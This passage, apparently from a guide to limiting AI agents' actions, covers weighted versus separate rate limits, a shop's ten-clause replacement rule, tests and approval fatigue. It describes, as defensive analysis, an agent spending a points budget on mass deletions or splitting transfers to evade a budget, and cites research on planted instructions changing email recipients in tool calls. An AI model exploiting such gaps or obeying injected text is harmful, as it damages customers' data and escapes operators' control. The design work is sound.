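Some limits cover several kinds of action with a single total. A *weighted limit* gives each kind of action a number of points and caps the sum. If an agent performs n₁ actions worth w₁ points each, n₂ worth w₂ points each, and so on, the gate checks that

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … ≤ B,

where B is the budget.

The Gmail API allows a user 6,000 quota units a minute. Sending a message uses 100 units, reading one uses 20 and listing messages uses 5, so a user can send 60 messages a minute, read 300, or do some mixture. Google describes the units as a measure of resource use, and they are a poor guide to harm. Permanently deleting a message uses 10 units, half as many as moving it to the trash. Creating a filter uses 5 units, a twentieth as many as sending one message, even though the filter can forward thousands.

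GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a simpler scheme. Most requests that read data count as one point and most that change data count as five, with a maximum of 900 points a minute for a single endpoint (the address for one kind of request). A program can therefore make up to 180 such changes a minute through one endpoint. GitHub separately limits requests that create content, such as comments, to 80 a minute and 500 an hour, so a program that creates content at the maximum rate reaches the hourly limit in just over six minutes.

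The EU's trading rule instead uses weights to give the same count to different ways of doing the same thing. A new limit order, which offers to buy or sell at a stated price or better, counts as one order, and so does cancelling it. Changing it counts as two, because the exchange treats a change as a cancellation followed by a new order. A trader therefore can't lower the count by editing orders instead of replacing them. A quote, which offers both to buy and to sell, counts as two orders, and changing it counts as four.

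The regulation doesn't count cancellations made when someone activates a kill switch to stop a trading program. An operator should exempt an agent's emergency stop too, or the agent might be unable to halt a mailing because it has used up its allowance.

Weights can also represent expected loss. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, argues that counting every effect as one unit treats a cancelled draft order like a signed long-term contract. Mohammadi proposes charging each action for the loss likely to remain after any refund or recovery, and adding up the charges across all of an organisation's agents.

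In Mohammadi's main simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of possible loss. The company could recover 75% of an order's value on average, but as a precaution, each order counted against the loss budget at 52% of its value, or $26,000 for the largest order. The $250,000 budget therefore allowed nine of the largest orders, compared with five if each counted at full value.

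A price alert then prompted many agents to buy at once. A gate that checked only each agent's own limits approved every purchase, and the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With the shared budget, exposure stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. Splitting a large transfer into small ones didn't get around the budget, because the charge depended on value rather than the number of calls. These results come from a simulation with assumed recovery rates. Mohammadi also found that losses could still exceed the limit when charges were wrong.

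### Spending the whole budget on one kind of action

Weighted limits work well when the actions use up the same resource, such as money, server time or a reviewer's minutes. They work badly when the manager wants to limit each kind of action for its own sake, because an agent can use the points meant for many harmless actions on one dangerous one.

Suppose the shop gives its agent 100 points a day. An email to one customer uses 1 point, an order update uses 1, a refund uses 5 and permanently deleting a customer uses 20. The manager expects a busy day to include 50 emails, 20 updates, two refunds and one deletion, which adds up to 100. But the agent could use all 100 points to delete five customers. At 121 rows per customer, as in the earlier example of a cascade, that would remove 605 rows.

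Giving deletions a higher weight doesn't solve this well. To keep deletions to at most c a day, each one has to weigh more than B/(c + 1). For one deletion a day and a budget of 100 points, that means more than 50, so a single legitimate deletion would use over half of the day's allowance. If the agent had already used 50 points on emails, it couldn't make the deletion at all.

A separate cap of one deletion a day avoids both problems. The cap applies however many points are left, and a deletion doesn't reduce the number of emails the agent can send. GitHub similarly sets separate limits on creating content alongside its points system. Mohammadi also allows separate budgets where harms, such as lost money and lost data, have no common unit.

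Research on a related problem supports separate limits. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that try to stop planted instructions from changing the values in an agent's tool calls. An outside text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it shouldn't choose the recipient. In one test, the filter made errors on 2.9% of all values, below the 10% the operator tolerated, but it let through every destination that an attacker had changed. Destinations were a small share of the values, so even a complete failure on them barely affected the overall error rate.

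Giving dangerous values more weight in the average didn't fix this reliably. With a target of 1%, the weighted versions either let through too many changed destinations or, for some models, blocked nearly all legitimate work. Separate limits for each type of value kept errors on destinations to 0.3% or less, but scored only 9–15% on usefulness, so they also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Rahman and colleagues measured error rates, not numbers of actions, but a points total can hide a rare and dangerous action for the same reason.

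### The shop's log under each unit

The table applies six possible units to the email entries in the shop's log. It assumes that no one appears twice.

| Unit | (a) | (b) | (d) | Total | Limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | kept |
| Calls to the mail provider, with retries | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | kept |
| Intended messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | kept |
| Distinct addresses entered | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 1,005 | broken |
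| Distinct people | 1,000 | 403 | 1 | 1,404 | broken |
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 403 | 2 | 1,405 | broken |

The database side consists of entry (c) alone.

| Unit | Total | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 1 | kept |
| Rows changed | 900 | broken |
| Row writes, including the audit table | 1,800 | broken |

The agent either kept well within the email limit or exceeded it at least twentyfold, depending on the unit. Entry (a) alone breaks the limit under any unit that involves recipients. On a day without entry (a), the choice between addresses and people would matter. The agent would have entered five addresses but, because of the staff list, reached 404 people.

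The counts of people and deliveries differ by only one here, because of the duplicate in entry (d). They would differ more on a day with many timeouts, or if the agent kept writing to the same customers.

### A replacement rule

The manager wanted to keep a mistake from reaching many customers or damaging many records before anyone noticed. The following rule replaces the original sentence and keeps its two numbers.

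> **Purpose.** These limits exist so that a mistake by an agent affects at most 50 people and 100 records before a person has checked it. Agents must not reach more than 50 people, or damage more than 100 records, by any route.
>
> 1. **People.** The shop's agents together may email at most 50 distinct addresses in any 24 hours, and any one address at most twice. An address stays in the count until 24 hours after the latest message to it.
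> 2. **Records.** The agents together may change at most 100 distinct records in any 24 hours, and any one record at most three times. A record is one order, customer or product, including all its rows.
> 3. **Permanent actions.** Agents may not delete a customer, or empty or remove a table, without a manager's approval for that action.
> 4. **Lists and other routes.** The gate counts To, Cc and Bcc addresses, replies, forwards and calendar invitations. It replaces a mailing list with its current members. If it can't determine how many people or records an action affects, it holds the action for a manager.
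> 5. **When units count.** The gate reserves units before an action starts. It returns them if the receiving system confirms that nothing happened, and keeps them if the result is unknown.
> 6. **Retries.** A retry keeps the original action's key and uses no further units under clauses 1 and 2. Software may retry only if the receiving system recognises the key or confirms that the earlier attempt failed. Every attempt counts towards a separate limit of 500 a day. After five failures in a row at the same action, the agent stops and alerts a manager.
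> 7. **Knock-on changes.** Emails and record changes that an agent's action sets off count as the agent's own, except for rows in the audit table. Agents may not edit mailing lists, forwarding rules, triggers or scheduled jobs.
> 8. **At the limit.** An action may bring a total exactly to its limit. If an action would exceed the limit, the gate refuses all of it and tells the agent how many units remain. The agent reports what it has left undone.
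> 9. **Exceptions.** A manager may approve a batch with a fixed text and a fixed list of recipients or records. The approval covers nothing else and expires after 24 hours. The gate counts the batch separately.
> 10. **Outages.** If the tally is unavailable, the gate refuses all emails and record changes.

Clause 8 settles whether the fiftieth person is allowed, which developers can easily leave unclear. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a gate that allows a step that exactly uses up the agent's risk budget, then stops the whole task. The shop's agent doesn't need to stop, because it can still answer people it has already written to. When a step would exceed the budget, the paper's gate makes the agent choose a different one, which is safe only if the gate also counts the alternatives correctly.

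Clause 9 follows Mohammadi's proposal to record approved exceptions in a separate account. Otherwise, one approved mailing to 400 people would use up the agents' allowance for the next day, or a manager would have to raise the ordinary limit and remember to lower it again.

The shop shouldn't use its mail provider's own limit as the gate. That limit is much higher than 50 and may not take effect immediately. Google's *Resolve errors* warns that the API can take several minutes to start refusing messages after a user exceeds the sending limit.

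The manager should also check the limits of 50 and 100 against normal use. The gate could run for two weeks without blocking anything, and the manager could then set each limit somewhat above the count on the busiest ordinary day. For comparison, Google expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard quotas it introduced for agent tools and other programs.

### Testing the rule

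The new rule would have changed what happened on the day of the log:

| Entry | Units needed | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1,000 people | refused |
| (b) | 403 people | refused |
| (c) | 900 records | refused |
| (d) | 1 person | sent once |

For entry (c), the gate can run the update in a transaction, count the 900 orders it changes, and roll it back. In entry (d), the software checks with the provider after the timeout, finds that the first copy went out, and doesn't retry. If it couldn't tell whether the first copy went out, it still wouldn't resend the message, and the agent would report the result as unknown. The day's totals are 1 of the 50 people allowed and none of the 100 records.

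Four entries don't test every clause, so the shop should add small cases on either side of each boundary. For example, when the agents have written to 49 addresses, a message to one new customer and one they have already written to should go through, but a message to two new customers shouldn't. The shop could also test a list inside a list, emails shortly before and after midnight, and two agents sending at the same moment. The four questions in Cao's audit of airline and shop policies can help find gaps in the wording before anyone writes code.

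A good rule also has to allow legitimate work. When the supplier failure makes 400 orders late, the agent needs to update all 400 orders and write to 400 customers, assuming one order each. At 50 people a day, the last customers would hear a week after the first, so the agent asks the manager for an exception and provides the proposed text, the 400 addresses and the matching order numbers.

The manager checks the text and a few of the orders, then approves the batch. The gate restricts the database update to the approved order numbers. To be safer, it could send the first 20 messages, wait an hour for complaints or bounced mail, and then send the rest. The agents' ordinary allowance stays at 50 people and 100 records, so they can keep answering other customers.

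The request for approval should include emails that the agent's actions would trigger automatically. If a trigger emailed customers about each status change, the update would send 400 more emails. These would go to the same 400 people, and nobody would get more than two messages, so neither the number of recipients nor the number of messages per person would give a warning. A manager who saw "800 messages to 400 people" would probably notice the duplication and cancel one of the mailings.

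### A count and a statement of purpose

The replacement rule contains both exact counts and a general statement, "Agents must not reach more than 50 people … by any route". An operator could try to use only one of them.

A count is useful because people can check it. Two people with the same log should arrive at the same total, and the agent can work out how much of its allowance is left. But a count covers only what its author thought to count. If the agent mistakenly adds a safety warning to a popular product's page, it has changed one record and sent no emails, but thousands of visitors may read the warning.

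The statement of purpose covers that case, along with any tool the shop adds later, but someone has to interpret it. A strict reading would forbid the agent from fixing a spelling mistake on a product page, because every correction there reaches thousands of visitors. A lenient reading, in which only direct messages "reach" people, would allow the false warning. An ordinary gate can't determine which reading is right, and two models might apply different ones, as the models in Cao's audit did with the airline's policy.

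It makes sense to use both a count and a statement of purpose, because they fail in different situations. The count limits the damage if the agent misjudges the purpose, and the statement gives the agent a reason to stop and ask when the count doesn't cover what it is about to do. The statement also helps the people who maintain the rule add to the count when they discover a new way for the agent to reach many people. GitHub's limits on creating content, for instance, cover actions taken on its website as well as those taken through both of its APIs.

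Cao similarly argues for general wording, because one clarifying sentence in the airline policy would also cover future tasks, which τ³-bench's changes to individual tasks don't. A statement of purpose matters most for actions that no tool or gate checks. The tools in the shop tasks made 32 checks of their own, so the gaps in the shop policy did no harm.

There is less evidence that agents behave better when a rule includes its reason. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends including the reason, arguing that the rule then carries over better to new situations. The recommendation draws on research into how people comply with rules, so an operator should test whether it holds for a particular agent.

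A default for unfamiliar actions can also make part of the statement enforceable. The EU's trading rule requires exchanges to count an unlisted order type as the most similar listed type. Mohammadi's system is stricter and charges the highest amount that could apply to an unrecognised action. Clause 4 of the shop's rule is stricter still, since it holds any action whose size the gate can't determine.

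### Objections to the longer rule

A limit that catches large mistakes also blocks some useful work. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the tolerated loss allowed all routine purchases but only 14% of those made after the price alert, and some of the refused purchases might have been good. The worst case for the shop would be an urgent product recall at night, when no manager is available to approve a mailing.

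The shop could approve a recall notice in advance, with fixed text and a fixed way of selecting recipients. This carries some risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not suit the later situation. A manager on call would be safer, if the shop can afford one.

The rule also replaces one sentence with ten clauses. Each clause needs code, tests and maintenance, and a mistake in any of them could leave a gap. A small shop may do better simplifying the agent's tools. If `send_email` accepts only one individual address per call and rejects mailing lists, 50 calls can reach at most 50 addresses. If another tool changes the status of one order per call, 100 calls can change at most 100 orders. A call counter is then enough, provided that the agent has no other way to send mail or reach the database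 and that its changes don't trigger others. The agent has to make more calls, which costs more, but the shop no longer needs most of the rule.

The objection about approvals is harder to answer, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, as some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

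*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

A numeric limit can reduce approval prompts, because the agent needs approval only for actions beyond the limit. Restricting what an agent can affect also reduces prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer. Approving a batch of 400 actions together also takes one decision instead of 400.

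The few remaining requests have to give a person enough information to make a real decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not include everything that person needs to know. A request to email 20 customers looks harmless unless it shows that the agent has already written to 50 others that day. Besides the size of the batch, the request should show the day's total, a sample of the people or records affected, and whether the shop can undo the action.

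The manager can also limit the requests themselves, for example to five a day. If the agent regularly needs more than that, its ordinary limits are probably too low for its work, or it is doing work that a person should take over.
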